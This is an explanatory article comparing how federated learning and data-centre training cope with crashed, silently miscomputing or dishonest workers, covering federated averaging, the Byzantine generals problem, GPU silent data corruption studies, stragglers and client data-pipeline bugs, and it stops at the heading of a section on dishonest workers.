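# Dishonest and faulty workers in federated learning, compared with training in a data centre

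## What is federated learning, and how does it differ from training in a data centre?

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on data held by many owners, without gathering that data in one place. Each owner, such as a phone user, hospital or bank, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting changes. The server merges those changes into the next version of the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), because "a loose federation of participating devices" does the training, coordinated by a central server.

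The usual alternative is training in a data centre, where one company runs the machines and has already collected the data. Both methods split the computation among many computers, some of which will return wrong results. The operator of a data centre has several ways to detect these errors, but a federated server has few, and some of its participants may be sending wrong results on purpose.

### Parameters, gradients and the parameter server

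A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The early federated experiments used small models, such as two that recognised handwritten digits and had 199,210 and 1,663,370 parameters. Training means searching for parameter values that make the model's mistakes small. The training program measures these mistakes with a score called the loss, which is high when the model does badly on an example and low when it does well.

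The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. A training step then moves every parameter a short way downhill:

new w = old w − η × g

Here w is the parameters, g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. For example, a toy model with a single parameter might have the loss (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3. At w = 1 the gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. With η = 0.1, the step takes w from 1 to 1.4, and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. Real training repeats this step many thousands of times, each time on a new random batch of examples. This method is called stochastic gradient descent.

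A training step on a large batch is easy to divide among machines, because the loss on the batch is the average of the losses on its examples, and so the gradient for the batch is the average of the gradients for its parts. In the classic data-centre arrangement, a parameter server holds the current parameters and sends them to a set of machines called workers. Each worker computes the gradient on its own slice of the batch and returns it, and the server averages the gradients and takes the step. Many modern clusters have no central server, and the workers add up the gradients among themselves using the same arithmetic. The vector that a worker sends back is called its update.

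Apart from rounding, the result is what one very large machine would have computed alone. A data centre therefore splits the work only for speed, and any worker could handle any slice.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues began with the same scheme and ran into the cost of communication. They expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less, and to take part only while charging on free wi-fi. Computing on the phone, by contrast, cost almost nothing. Their algorithm, federated averaging, therefore has each client (a worker that also owns the data it trains on) take many steps between messages. It runs in rounds:

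1. Selection. The server picks a random fraction of the clients that are currently available.
2. Broadcast. The server sends every chosen client the current parameters.
3. Local training. Each client runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data. A client with 600 examples that goes through them 20 times in batches of 50 takes 240 steps before it reports anything.
4. Upload. The client returns its new parameters or, what comes to the same thing, the difference between those and the ones it received. The examples themselves stay where they are.
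5. Weighted average. The server averages what it has received, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of examples, and the next round starts from the result.

Suppose the model has one parameter, currently 1.5, and three clients take part. Two of them hold 100 examples each and send updates of 0.2 and 0.4. The third holds 200 examples and sends 0.3. The server computes

(100 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.4 + 200 × 0.3) / 400 = 120 / 400 = 0.3

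and moves the parameter to 1.8. A plain average of the three numbers would also give 0.3, so the weights happen not to matter here. They would if the third client had sent 0.6: the weighted average would then be 0.45 and the plain one 0.4. Since the server never sees the examples, it cannot count them either, and has to take each client's word for its weight.

With one full-batch step per client, the method is ordinary gradient descent split across the clients. With 240 steps per client, it no longer is, and it was not obvious that it should work, because two neural networks can solve the same task with quite different parameter values, and a network with the average of those values may fail at the task. McMahan and colleagues saw this when they averaged two digit recognisers trained from different random starting points. When both models started from the same point and then trained on different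 data, the average did better than either model. The broadcast gives every client that common starting point. In their experiments, federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than the one-step method.

The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives rough figures for a typical phone deployment. Between a million and ten billion devices are eligible, 50 to 5,000 train in each round, and the model needs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

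### Why the data stays with its owners

The original motive was privacy. The most useful training data for a phone keyboard is what people type, which includes their passwords and private messages. Public text such as Wikipedia is a poor substitute because people don't write messages in that style. McMahan and colleagues presented their method as an application of data minimisation, the principle that a service should collect no more data than its purpose requires. They took the principle from a 2012 White House report on consumer privacy. Article 5 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation also requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" (quoted in *SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning).

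Several companies may want a model trained on their combined records but be unable to pool them because of confidentiality or the law. Avent and colleagues add that even a single company may be unable to combine its data across regions. Medicine is the standard example. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, points out that the total number of patients may be large, but their records are spread across many separate health systems, and cost, privacy and regulation prevent the records from being combined.

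Federated learning alone does not keep the data secret, because updates carry traces of it. McMahan and colleagues gave the example of a simple language model with one input for each word in the dictionary, where the non-zero entries in a client's gradient reveal exactly which words its user typed. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns against assuming that either the updates or the finished model count as anonymous data (European Union, 2025). Operators therefore often add further protection, such as secure aggregation or differential privacy. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the sum of the updates but no individual update. Differential privacy guarantees that one person's data hardly changes the output, usually by adding random noise.

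The method also does nothing to ensure that the updates are correct. The averaging formula accepts any vector of the right length, even one unrelated to the client's data. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that "never respond or send corrupted updates" among the practical problems of a real system, but treated them as outside the scope of their paper. According to the European Union briefing, the data behind the updates poses a related problem, because nobody can compare one source with another or examine the whole collection, and it may be hard to judge whether a given source is credible.

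### Data centre, cross-silo and cross-device

The two main forms of federated learning are cross-device, where the clients are a very large number of personal devices, and cross-silo, where they are a few organisations. The table compares both with training in a data centre and is based mostly on a comparison by Avent and colleagues.

| | Data centre | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|---|
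| Who owns the machines | One operator, or the cloud company it rents from | The participating organisations | Private individuals |
| Who can read the data | Any worker can read any part | Each client reads only its own | Each client reads only its own |
| Who can reshuffle the data | The operator, at will | Nobody | Nobody |
| Number of workers | 1 to 1,000 | 2 to 100 | Up to ten billion |
| Availability | Nearly always | Nearly always | A fraction at a time, with a daily rhythm |
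| Identity | Each worker has a name | Each client has a name | The server has no client identifiers |
| Repeated participation | Possible in every round | Possible in every round | Probably once per training task |

The first figure for the number of workers is out of date, since the largest training clusters now contain tens of thousands of chips or more. The other contrasts mostly still hold.

The two forms of federated learning pose different problems for the server. A hospital in a cross-silo project is identifiable, and presumably has a contract and a reputation to lose. But it may be one of only ten participants, and it can send an update in every round. A single phone among thousands has little weight in the average, but the server has no record that would identify a phone that misbehaved last week. The server must also allow for 5 per cent or more of the phones in a round dropping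 out, because a battery ran low or someone picked up the device.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from the production training of a Japanese language model for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. Google's older federated system trained the model for 38 days, in 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each. Over that time, 35.5 million devices were available to the servers, and 8.5 million of them contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. The system also favoured phones that were available often, or at hours when few others were.

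The "probably once" in the last row of the table is too low for Google's keyboard. Three thousand rounds of 6,500 phones make 19.5 million contributions, an average of a little over two for each phone that took part. For an English model on the same system, a single phone could have joined up to eight of the first 5,000 rounds, which is still far less often than a hospital, which takes part constantly.

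Google has since changed the design so that phones no longer compute updates. Instead, they encrypt their training data and upload it, and Google's servers train the model inside trusted execution environments, hardware that hides its memory from the machine's operator and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Each upload carries a policy naming the programs that may decrypt it, and Google publishes those programs in a public log. For the Japanese model, the servers collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used every one. So far the models are small, with at most 10 million parameters, and the protection depends on hardware with known weaknesses, as Daly and colleagues acknowledge.

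Whether the new system is still federated learning depends on the definition. Avent and colleagues require each client's raw data to be "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred", and the new system does not meet that requirement. In 2024 Google proposed a wider definition, under which clients must keep control over their data and over the programs that may use it, wherever the computing takes place. Most research on faulty and dishonest workers assumes the older arrangement, in which clients compute the updates.

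Apple has used federated learning for Siri's speech recognition and its QuickType keyboard. Meta built a system in which phones compute gradients and trusted hardware on the server adds them up. In cross-silo federated learning, hospitals have trained jointly on medical records and banks on payment fraud. Canada is now backing 14 projects with 55 partners that work on federated health data, according to ICT&health's *Canada builds national health data network for AI*, published in September 2026. The Digital Health & Discovery Platform's *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action* describes a Canadian effort to let researchers analyse patient data without moving it between institutions.

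### Four powers of a data-centre operator

Going by the table, a data-centre operator can respond to a suspicious result in four ways that a federated server cannot. The operator can inspect the data, recompute the result elsewhere, reassign the data, or replace the machine.

Inspecting the data catches mundane errors, which may well be the most common. For example, a bug in the software that prepares the data might invert the pixels of every image or run words together. In a data centre, an engineer can see the problem by opening a few files. In federated learning, the client prepares the data, and Avent and colleagues note that the server has no direct way to detect such a bug. The server receives an update that the client has calculated correctly from corrupted data. It can ask clients for summary statistics about their data, as the European Union briefing suggests, but a client willing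 to forge an update could also forge those statistics.

The most direct way to check a worker is to recompute its answer. In a data centre, the operator can give a second machine the same parameters and examples and compare the two answers. If they differ by more than rounding can explain, at least one machine is wrong, and a third run will usually show which. A federated server cannot do this because it does not have the examples, and the only machine that does is the worker being checked. Researchers have designed defences based on recomputing, often with rigorous guarantees, but Avent and colleagues observe that these generally assume the server can read the data or shuffle it globally, so they do not transfer directly to federated learning.

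Being able to reassign data makes bad gradients easier to detect in a data centre. When the operator shuffles the whole dataset and distributes it at random, honest workers' gradients differ only because of random sampling, so an unusual one stands out. The operator can then give the same examples to another worker to see whether the problem comes from the data or the machine. In federated learning, the division of the data is fixed and reflects what each person does. One person may write in dialect, while another photographs only dogs. McMahan and colleagues allowed for the loss on one client's data to be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall loss. This variation among honest clients is called heterogeneity, and it makes bad updates harder to detect.

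Finally, a data centre operator can replace a bad machine and carry on with the same data. A federated server can refuse a client's updates, but it then loses that client's data. This hardly matters when the client is one phone out of millions, but a project may no longer be worth running if it loses the only hospital that treats a certain rare tumour.

A data centre is still at risk, because its operator often trains on text written by strangers, in quantities that no one could read. The operator's ability to inspect the data is therefore partly theoretical. However, the operator does have an advantage in timing. Avent and colleagues point out that someone who plants bad data in an ordinary dataset often gets one attempt, before training starts, whereas a federated client that takes part repeatedly can watch the model change and adjust its attack.

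Google's new system restores some of these powers. Because the encrypted examples are now on the server side, the training program can divide them freely among several protected machines and resume from a saved state when a machine fails. In principle, it could also run the same calculation twice. However, no Google engineer can look at the examples, and a phone can still upload invented ones, although a dishonest owner can no longer send an arbitrary vector straight into the average.

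### Faulty, dishonest and Byzantine workers

A faulty worker unintentionally sends wrong results or none at all. Examples are a phone that loses its connection halfway through a round and a server whose processor occasionally multiplies two numbers incorrectly. A dishonest worker deliberately departs from the agreed procedure, for instance by sending a vector designed to spoil the model or by changing the labels on its data before training. An honest client with unusual data is neither faulty nor dishonest, even if its update looks just as odd.

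The server usually cannot tell whether a worker is faulty or dishonest, so theorists assume the worst. A Byzantine worker may send anything. The term describes what a worker is assumed to be able to do, and it covers any fault or lie, including lies that several workers coordinate.

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. In it, the generals of an army camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan, but they can communicate only by messenger, and some are traitors who "may do anything they wish". Lamport, Shostak and Pease were concerned with computer systems in which a broken component sends conflicting information to different parts of the system, a kind of failure they thought engineers often overlooked. Lamport later recalled that the generals were at first Albanian, because Albania was so closed that no one there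 seemed likely to take offence, until a colleague, Jack Goldberg, realised that there were Albanians outside Albania.

Their best-known result is that, when messages carry no signatures, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. The smallest case has a commander and two lieutenants, one of whom may be lying, or the commander may be the traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant is ordered to attack, then hears from the second that the commander ordered a retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases. Since the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant has to attack. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant has to obey an order to retreat, so a treacherous commander can make one attack and the other retreat. Lamport and colleagues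 extended the argument to larger armies, showing that coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. The limit disappears if messages carry signatures that nobody can forge.

The two-thirds rule does not carry over to a federated server, because it applies to generals who have to agree among themselves, with no one in charge whom they can all trust. Federated clients report to a single server, and in most of the research that server is honest and sends everybody the same model. Researchers kept the assumption that traitors can do anything. They usually consider n workers in a round, of which up to f may be Byzantine, and ask how close the server can still get to the average of the honest updates.

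A defence that passes this test also covers accidents, so there is no need to work out whether a bad update was deliberate or accidental. But the assumption may be harsher than the real threat. Avent and colleagues raise this possibility for attackers who can corrupt a client's data but not the program that computes its update. A defence built for that narrower case might work better.

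## How do workers fail when nobody means harm, and who can notice?

In any training run that uses thousands of workers, some will crash and others will keep running but return wrong results. A crash is easy to notice because the worker stops sending updates. A wrong result arrives on time and looks like any other update, so somebody has to check the numbers to find it. The most detailed measurements of these failures come from data centres, where the operator can take a suspect machine out of service and test it.

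### Crashes in a data centre

Large models train on GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. In most large runs, every GPU has to finish a step before any of them can start the next, so one crash stops them all. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 78 per cent of them to hardware. Recovery was mostly automatic, and Meta still spent more than 90 per cent of the time training.

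Meta's later runs are larger, but the machines seem to fail less often. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 machines for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. The most common cause was the GPUs' memory, at 22.9 per cent. With eight GPUs to a machine, the comparable Llama 3 figure works out at 3.8 interruptions. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a small cluster of 504 GPUs.

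Many crashes need no repair. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 per cent of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73 per cent in a separate study of 256 GPUs.

Larger clusters still lose more time. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes, nearly three times the rate predicted by scaling up the 32,000-GPU job's failure rate in proportion to cluster size. Restarting takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave as little as 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44 per cent.

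One solution is to divide the cluster into replicas, groups of several thousand GPUs that each hold a full copy of the model and train on their own share of the data. When a GPU fails, only its replica stops. When the replica returns, it copies the current parameters from the others and contributes a gradient of zero for the step it missed. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on useful work to 80 per cent.

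A data centre run this way resembles federated averaging, which has always proceeded with whichever clients report. But the data centre's operator has shuffled the data, so a missing replica removes only a random sample of it. Salpekar and colleagues tested the method on 256 GPUs and found no significant harm to the model.

### Silent data corruption

A processor can also get a calculation wrong without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The cause is usually a manufacturing defect or wear, and occasionally radiation. Memory chips store extra bits, known as error-correcting codes, that reveal most accidental changes, but the circuits that do the arithmetic have much less protection.

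*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) quotes two early estimates of how often silent data corruption happens. Meta attributed 6 of the 419 interruptions in Llama 3's training to it, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. In a newer Meta training job, silent corruption or related numerical errors caused 37 of 678 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters in a two-trillion-parameter model suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

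Counts of interruptions miss corruption that doesn't interrupt training. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, looked for such corruption with AEGIS, a program that checks calculations while a model trains. In 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure. That is about one incident every two million GPU-hours, or one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs, in line with Google's estimate.

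One of the checks in AEGIS uses an old trick for matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the training time. Suppose a GPU has multiplied two tables of numbers:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], AB = [19 22; 43 50]

The rows of AB add up to 41 and 93. Adding up the rows of B first gives 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those two numbers gives the same totals: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. For large tables, this takes far less computation than repeating the whole multiplication. If the GPU had returned 51 instead of 50, the second row of AB would add up to 94 instead of 93, revealing the error.

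Rounding also causes small mismatches, so AEGIS keeps some of the numbers and repeats the suspicious calculation when the GPU is idle. Other checks use results that training programs already compute twice to save memory. Together, the checks slowed training by 0.86 per cent. Other methods later found one faulty GPU that AEGIS had missed.

Testing the hardware before training catches only some of these faults. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's hours-long diagnostic tests on eight machines known to corrupt results, and the tests caught two. These were bound to be hard cases, because all eight had already passed strict screening. An earlier estimate of the detection rate was about 70 per cent. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from ByteDance, reports that standard tests missed more than 60 per cent of defective GPUs.

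Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs in detail. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPU entered service, while 40 per cent appeared about a year later. Some GPUs failed every time they repeated the calculation that had revealed the fault, and others failed about once in a hundred million attempts. Many faults depend on the exact numbers in the calculation, so a GPU can pass a general test and then fail on real training data.

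Engineers tend to suspect their own code first, and may spend weeks looking for a bug that does not exist. In one case, they restarted training ten times from the same saved state. The loss jumped in six runs, at different steps, whereas a software bug would usually cause a jump at the same step each time. They eventually took the machines offline and found a defective GPU.

### What wrong calculations do to a model

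Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent corruption and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data, executing every instruction in the same order, so any difference had to come from the fault.

In one experiment, the researchers copied the healthy machine's parameters to the faulty one after every step to measure how much damage a single step could do. In the worst case, the error in the gradient was only 5.1 per cent of the size of the gradient. In another experiment, they let the errors build up. The faulty machines had almost the same loss as the healthy ones, but their parameters drifted steadily away from those of the healthy machines. One machine made no errors for 450 steps and then began to drift like the rest.

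A fault can change a model's parameters without making the model worse. When Ma and colleagues trained a finished language model further on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed no more than if the training examples had come in another order. On one machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of training for a reading test, and the resulting model scored zero, against 90.8 per cent for the healthy machine's.

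Faulty machines are rare and unpredictable, so other researchers create the errors themselves. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped chosen bits during matrix multiplication on a single GPU. The numbers were in a 16-bit format that works like scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect.

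*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much flipping one exponent bit changes a number. If exponent bits are numbered from zero, flipping bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides by the same amount. The factor is 2⁸, or 256, for bit 3 and 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion, for bit 6. Small gradients have more zeros among their exponent bits, so a flip is more likely to enlarge them.

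Training programs usually clip the gradient, scaling it down if it exceeds a set length. Altenbernd and colleagues found that clipping contained most of the damage, except when the gradient's length came out as infinite. The scaling factor is then the limit divided by infinity, which is zero, so the whole gradient becomes zero and the step is wasted. On a cluster, one bad GPU could waste the work of thousands this way, although the researchers tested only one GPU.

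They then trained models of three sizes for 10,000 steps, with faults that occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. In some runs, a detector checked for sudden changes in the size of the parameter updates and repeated any suspicious step. The table shows the final loss, where lower is better.

| | 60 million parameters | 350 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
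| Faults | 3.61 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| Faults, with suspicious steps repeated | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |

Each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average. Real faults are much rarer than those tested. In shorter runs of the smallest model, faults at every step raised the loss from 4.30 to 7.38, but a fault in one step out of a thousand made no measurable difference.

Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments for *LLM-PRISM* (2026). They simulated defects in the circuits of a common Nvidia GPU, recorded more than 6,000 error patterns, and replayed them in 7,664 complete training runs. Each run trained a small language model, with 124 or 355 million parameters, on 16 GPUs, one of which was faulty. Depending on the number format and the model, 57 to 76 per cent of the runs produced a model whose score at predicting text was within 1 per cent of that of a model trained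 without faults. Faults that occurred in 1 per cent of steps or fewer did not measurably harm this score.

Some of the other runs crashed, and in some the loss shot up and never recovered. Both failures tend to trigger the standard check for NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. But some runs settled at too high a loss without producing a NaN, and in others the loss looked normal while the parameters slowly moved away from where they should have been. Tyagi and colleagues gave two language tests to models whose loss had stayed near normal, and they scored lower than models trained without faults. This is less reassuring than Ma and colleagues' results, and suggests that a normal loss curve is weak evidence that a model is unharmed.

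The studies also disagree about which calculations are most vulnerable. Each training step has a forward pass, which makes predictions, and a backward pass, which works out the gradient. Altenbernd and colleagues found that faults in the forward pass did little lasting harm. Tyagi and colleagues found that they did damage, but that errors in the final gradients mattered little because averaging over 16 GPUs shrank them. Altenbernd and colleagues used one GPU, so they had no such averaging, which may explain part of the difference.

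Xia and colleagues studied errors in the forward pass of two small models. The errors that did the most lasting damage were in the queries and keys, the numbers used to calculate how relevant each earlier word is to the current one. These errors barely changed the loss when they happened. Errors elsewhere in the forward pass made the loss jump, but their effect mostly faded. An operator who watches only for jumps in the loss would therefore miss the more harmful faults.

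### How an operator repairs a run

The standard protection against crashes is the checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and other training state that the program saves at regular intervals. After a crash, the operator replaces the broken machine, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the training from that point. This works because the operator can swap machines and give any of them any data. Recovering from silent corruption is harder because the last checkpoint may already contain the damage, so the operator has to work out when the errors began and load a checkpoint from before then.

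Recomputing takes less work if the operator catches the error quickly. Altenbernd and colleagues' detector added about 1 per cent to the training time, and repeating one step discards far less work than going back to a checkpoint. However, they switched the faults off during each repeat. If a GPU made the same mistake twice, the two results would match and the error would look like a correct answer, so the safest test is to repeat the calculation on another machine.

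Repeating every computation would roughly double the computing required. Ma and colleagues suggest a spare replica that repeats a different worker's computation at each step, so that it checks all of them in turn. Xia and colleagues repeat only the computation of queries and keys and use less demanding checks for the rest, which slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance test their cluster only after something looks wrong. Their system splits the cluster into two halves and gives both the same data. The halves should produce identical results down to the last bit, and the first mismatch shows which group of machines to remove. Training can resume within an hour, while engineers look for the exact GPU offline. By July 2026, the system had dealt with 40 incidents.

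Comparing machines' answers to find faults requires every healthy machine to give exactly the same answer. Healthy machines ordinarily give different answers, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can vary. Operators have to make the order and any random choices the same on every machine before they can treat a difference as a fault.

Another check compares the replicas of the model, which should hold identical parameters after every step. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes regularly computing a short fingerprint of each replica and comparing the fingerprints. This caught defective GPUs and some bugs in the developers' own software. But if a GPU corrupts a gradient before the averaging, every replica receives the same wrong average and the fingerprints still match, as Altenbernd and colleagues point out about a similar scheme.

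An operator that finds a faulty GPU has to remove it. Lei and colleagues restarted one instead, and it passed every test, but the fault came back a month later. As ByteDance removed the GPUs that AEGIS identified, incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the trial to 5 in the second.

A federated server can use very little of this. It can save checkpoints because it holds the model, but the phones that took part in the lost rounds may no longer be available to repeat them. It cannot recompute an update without the client's data. It would learn nothing by comparing fingerprints, since honest clients train on different data and send back different parameters.

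### Clients that report late or not at all

Avent and colleagues describe three kinds of unintended failure in federated learning: missing reports, bugs in the client's data pipeline and noisy updates. Missing reports are the easiest to notice because the server sends out a model and gets nothing back. The server usually cannot tell, however, whether the phone lost its connection, ran low on battery or is just slow. Slow workers are called stragglers.

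The server sets a deadline for each round and averages the updates that have arrived by then. If it waited for every phone, the round would take as long as the slowest one, and a phone that had switched off would stall it forever. Federated averaging needs no change to work this way, but a round with few reports gives a noisier average. Dropouts cause more trouble under secure aggregation because the clients have to complete it together.

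The usual precaution is over-selection, which means inviting more clients than the round needs. Suppose the server wants 1,000 updates and expects 10 per cent of phones to drop out. If it invites 1,300, about 1,170 should finish, and it can close the round when the first 1,000 have reported. The round is quick and almost certain to succeed, but the server throws away the work of the last 170 or so phones.

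But these 170 are not a random sample. Suppose that 910 of the phones are new and 390 are old and slower. After 10 per cent of each group drop out, 819 new phones and 351 old ones are left. If all the new phones finish first, the server accepts 819 updates from them and only 181 from the old ones. Old phones then make up 30 per cent of the clients but contribute 18 per cent of the updates.

This matters if people with old phones use them differently. Say the new phones' updates for some parameter average 0.2 and the old phones' average 0.6. The average over everyone who was invited would be

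0.70 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.32

but the server gets

0.819 × 0.2 + 0.181 × 0.6 = 0.27

More rounds will not help, because the error goes the same way every time. If phones dropped out at random, the error would change direction from round to round and mostly cancel out. The server would not see the problem in the training loss either, if it calculates the loss from the same clients that report.

Speed is only one source of bias. Avent and colleagues point out that if phones train only while charging, their availability may depend on whether their owners work days or nights. A phone that connects when few others do is more likely to be selected, so people in unusual time zones can end up with too much influence. Slow networks can exclude whole regions. Some of these effects can oppose each other. A phone with little data finishes sooner and is more likely to make the deadline, but weighting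 by the number of examples gives more influence to people who use the app a lot.

If the server could identify which groups were missing, it could give their remaining members more weight. In cross-device learning it often cannot, because the system deliberately keeps no client identifiers. Waiting longer for clients to report reduces the bias but slows down every round. The problem is easier to see in a cross-silo project, where the server can identify which hospital has failed to report and someone can call its IT department.

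### A bug in the client's data pipeline

Each client has its own data pipeline, the software that turns raw records into training examples. If the pipeline has a bug, the server still receives a normal-looking update on time.

Take the bug mentioned earlier that inverts the pixels of an image, so that black ink on white paper becomes white ink on black. Suppose an app trains a model to tell a handwritten 1 from a 0, and a faulty version of the app inverts the images on 20 per cent of phones. To keep the arithmetic short, let the model look only at the darkness x of the central pixel, from 0 for white to 1 for black. A 1 has ink there, with x = 0.9, and a 0 does not, with x = 0.1. The model has a single parameter w and computes the score

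s = w × (x − 0.5)

which should be +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0. The loss is the squared difference between the score and its target.

On a healthy phone, x − 0.5 is 0.4 for a 1 and −0.4 for a 0. In both cases the loss comes to (0.4w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 2.5. Inverting the image turns x into 1 − x and reverses the sign of x − 0.5. On an affected phone the loss is therefore (0.4w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −2.5. If training starts at w = 0, healthy phones send a gradient of −0.8 and affected phones send +0.8. With 20 per cent of phones affected and equal weights, the average is

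0.8 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.48

so the first step is only 60 per cent as long as it should be. Training ends at w = 1.5 instead of 2.5. If half the phones had the bug, the gradients would cancel out and the model would learn nothing.

At w = 1.5 the scores still have the right sign on healthy phones, so the model classifies every digit correctly there, but it gets every digit wrong on affected phones. A large neural network might learn to classify both kinds of image, and the bug would then do less damage and could go unnoticed for longer.

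The server cannot open the misread images, but it can ask clients to test the model on their own data and report its accuracy. In this example, a fifth of the phones would report zero. That shows something is wrong, but the cause could just as well be mislabelled digits or an unfamiliar style of handwriting. If the server was allowed to collect version numbers, it might find that all the bad results came from one version of the app, which would be a strong clue.

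Avent and colleagues describe a proposal by Augenstein and others for letting engineers look at examples without seeing anyone's real data. The clients use differential privacy while jointly training a generative model, which learns to produce new examples that resemble their data. For the pixel bug, the server could train one generator on phones where the digit reader works well and another on phones where it fails. The first would draw dark digits on a light background, and the second would draw light digits on a dark one. An engineer could then look for the cause in the code. The same approach could expose a bug that runs words together, because the generator would reproduce the run-together words.

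The method is better suited to common bugs than to rare ones. Differential privacy limits each person's influence, so a bug on a handful of phones would leave little trace in the generated images. The method also requires further rounds of training, so it is only worth using once someone suspects a problem. Avent and colleagues still list debugging without access to the raw data as an open challenge.

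In cross-silo learning, the client can find the bug more easily than the server can. A hospital's own staff can look at its scans, and may clean the data before training begins. A phone's owner has no practical way to inspect the training examples an app has prepared, and probably does not know they exist.

### Noisy and broken updates

Updates can also be wrong because the data is poor or because something distorts the numbers on the way to the server. Avent and colleagues give the examples of a low-resolution camera whose pictures the phone enlarges, and a user who accidentally marks a useful recommendation as irrelevant. The server receives an update that differs somewhat from the others, but an honest client's update may differ too.

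Averaging removes much of this noise if the clients' errors are independent and have no common direction. If each client's error in some parameter has a typical size of 1, the error in the average of n clients is about 1/√n, which is 0.03 for 1,000 phones and 0.32 for ten hospitals. Averaging does not help when many clients share an error, as they might if they all had the same model of camera.

A phone's processor can miscalculate just as a GPU can. An error of 5 per cent in one update hardly matters when it is averaged with several thousand others, but averaging doesn't protect the model from an update that is wildly wrong. If a flipped bit makes a number 18 billion billion times too large, dividing it by a few thousand still leaves an error large enough to ruin the model. A single NaN turns the whole average into NaN, however many clients take part. If the server can inspect individual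 updates, it can easily reject those that contain NaN or are far too large.

A plausible-looking update from a broken client is harder to catch. Konstantin and Mukhopadhyay (2025), in *Don't Reach for the Stars*, simulated clients that malfunctioned in three ways. Some added random noise to their parameters, some reversed the sign of their parameters and rescaled them, and others sent random starting values, as if training had never run. The first two are standard attacks in the literature, while the third represents a technical failure such as a broken data pipeline.

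If a client's training program fails to start, the client may send back its random starting values, and a server that does nothing about this will average them into the model. Suppose nine of ten clients agree that a parameter should be 2.0, and the tenth sends a random value of −1.0. With equal weights, the average is 1.7. In each later round, the nine working clients use part of their training to correct the error, but the tenth sends another random value, which again gets a tenth of the weight.

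The server has no data to test the updates on, so most defences compare the parameters with one another. Konstantin and Mukhopadhyay object that two models with similar parameters can make quite different predictions. In their alternative, clients send their models directly to each other, without a central server. Each client tests the models it receives on its own held-out data, then averages only those whose predictions agree well enough with its own model's.

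In effect, each client can inspect a model's behaviour on real data, as the operator of a data centre could. Konstantin, Zachow and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *Beyond Parameter Space*, tested a refined version on five datasets and found that it consistently did better than nine other methods, with and without a server. The malfunctions were simulated, so the experiments cannot show how often a hospital's software fails in practice, or whether it fails in these ways.

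With ten clients, the extra checking takes 90 model transfers per round instead of the 20 needed with a server, and every client has to test nine models. Konstantin and colleagues think this is worthwhile in medical imaging, where there are few clients and mistakes are serious. It would be impractical for millions of phones. Each hospital also has to send its model to all the others, and since models carry traces of their training data, more people could look for those traces.

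## What can one dishonest worker do to an averaged model?

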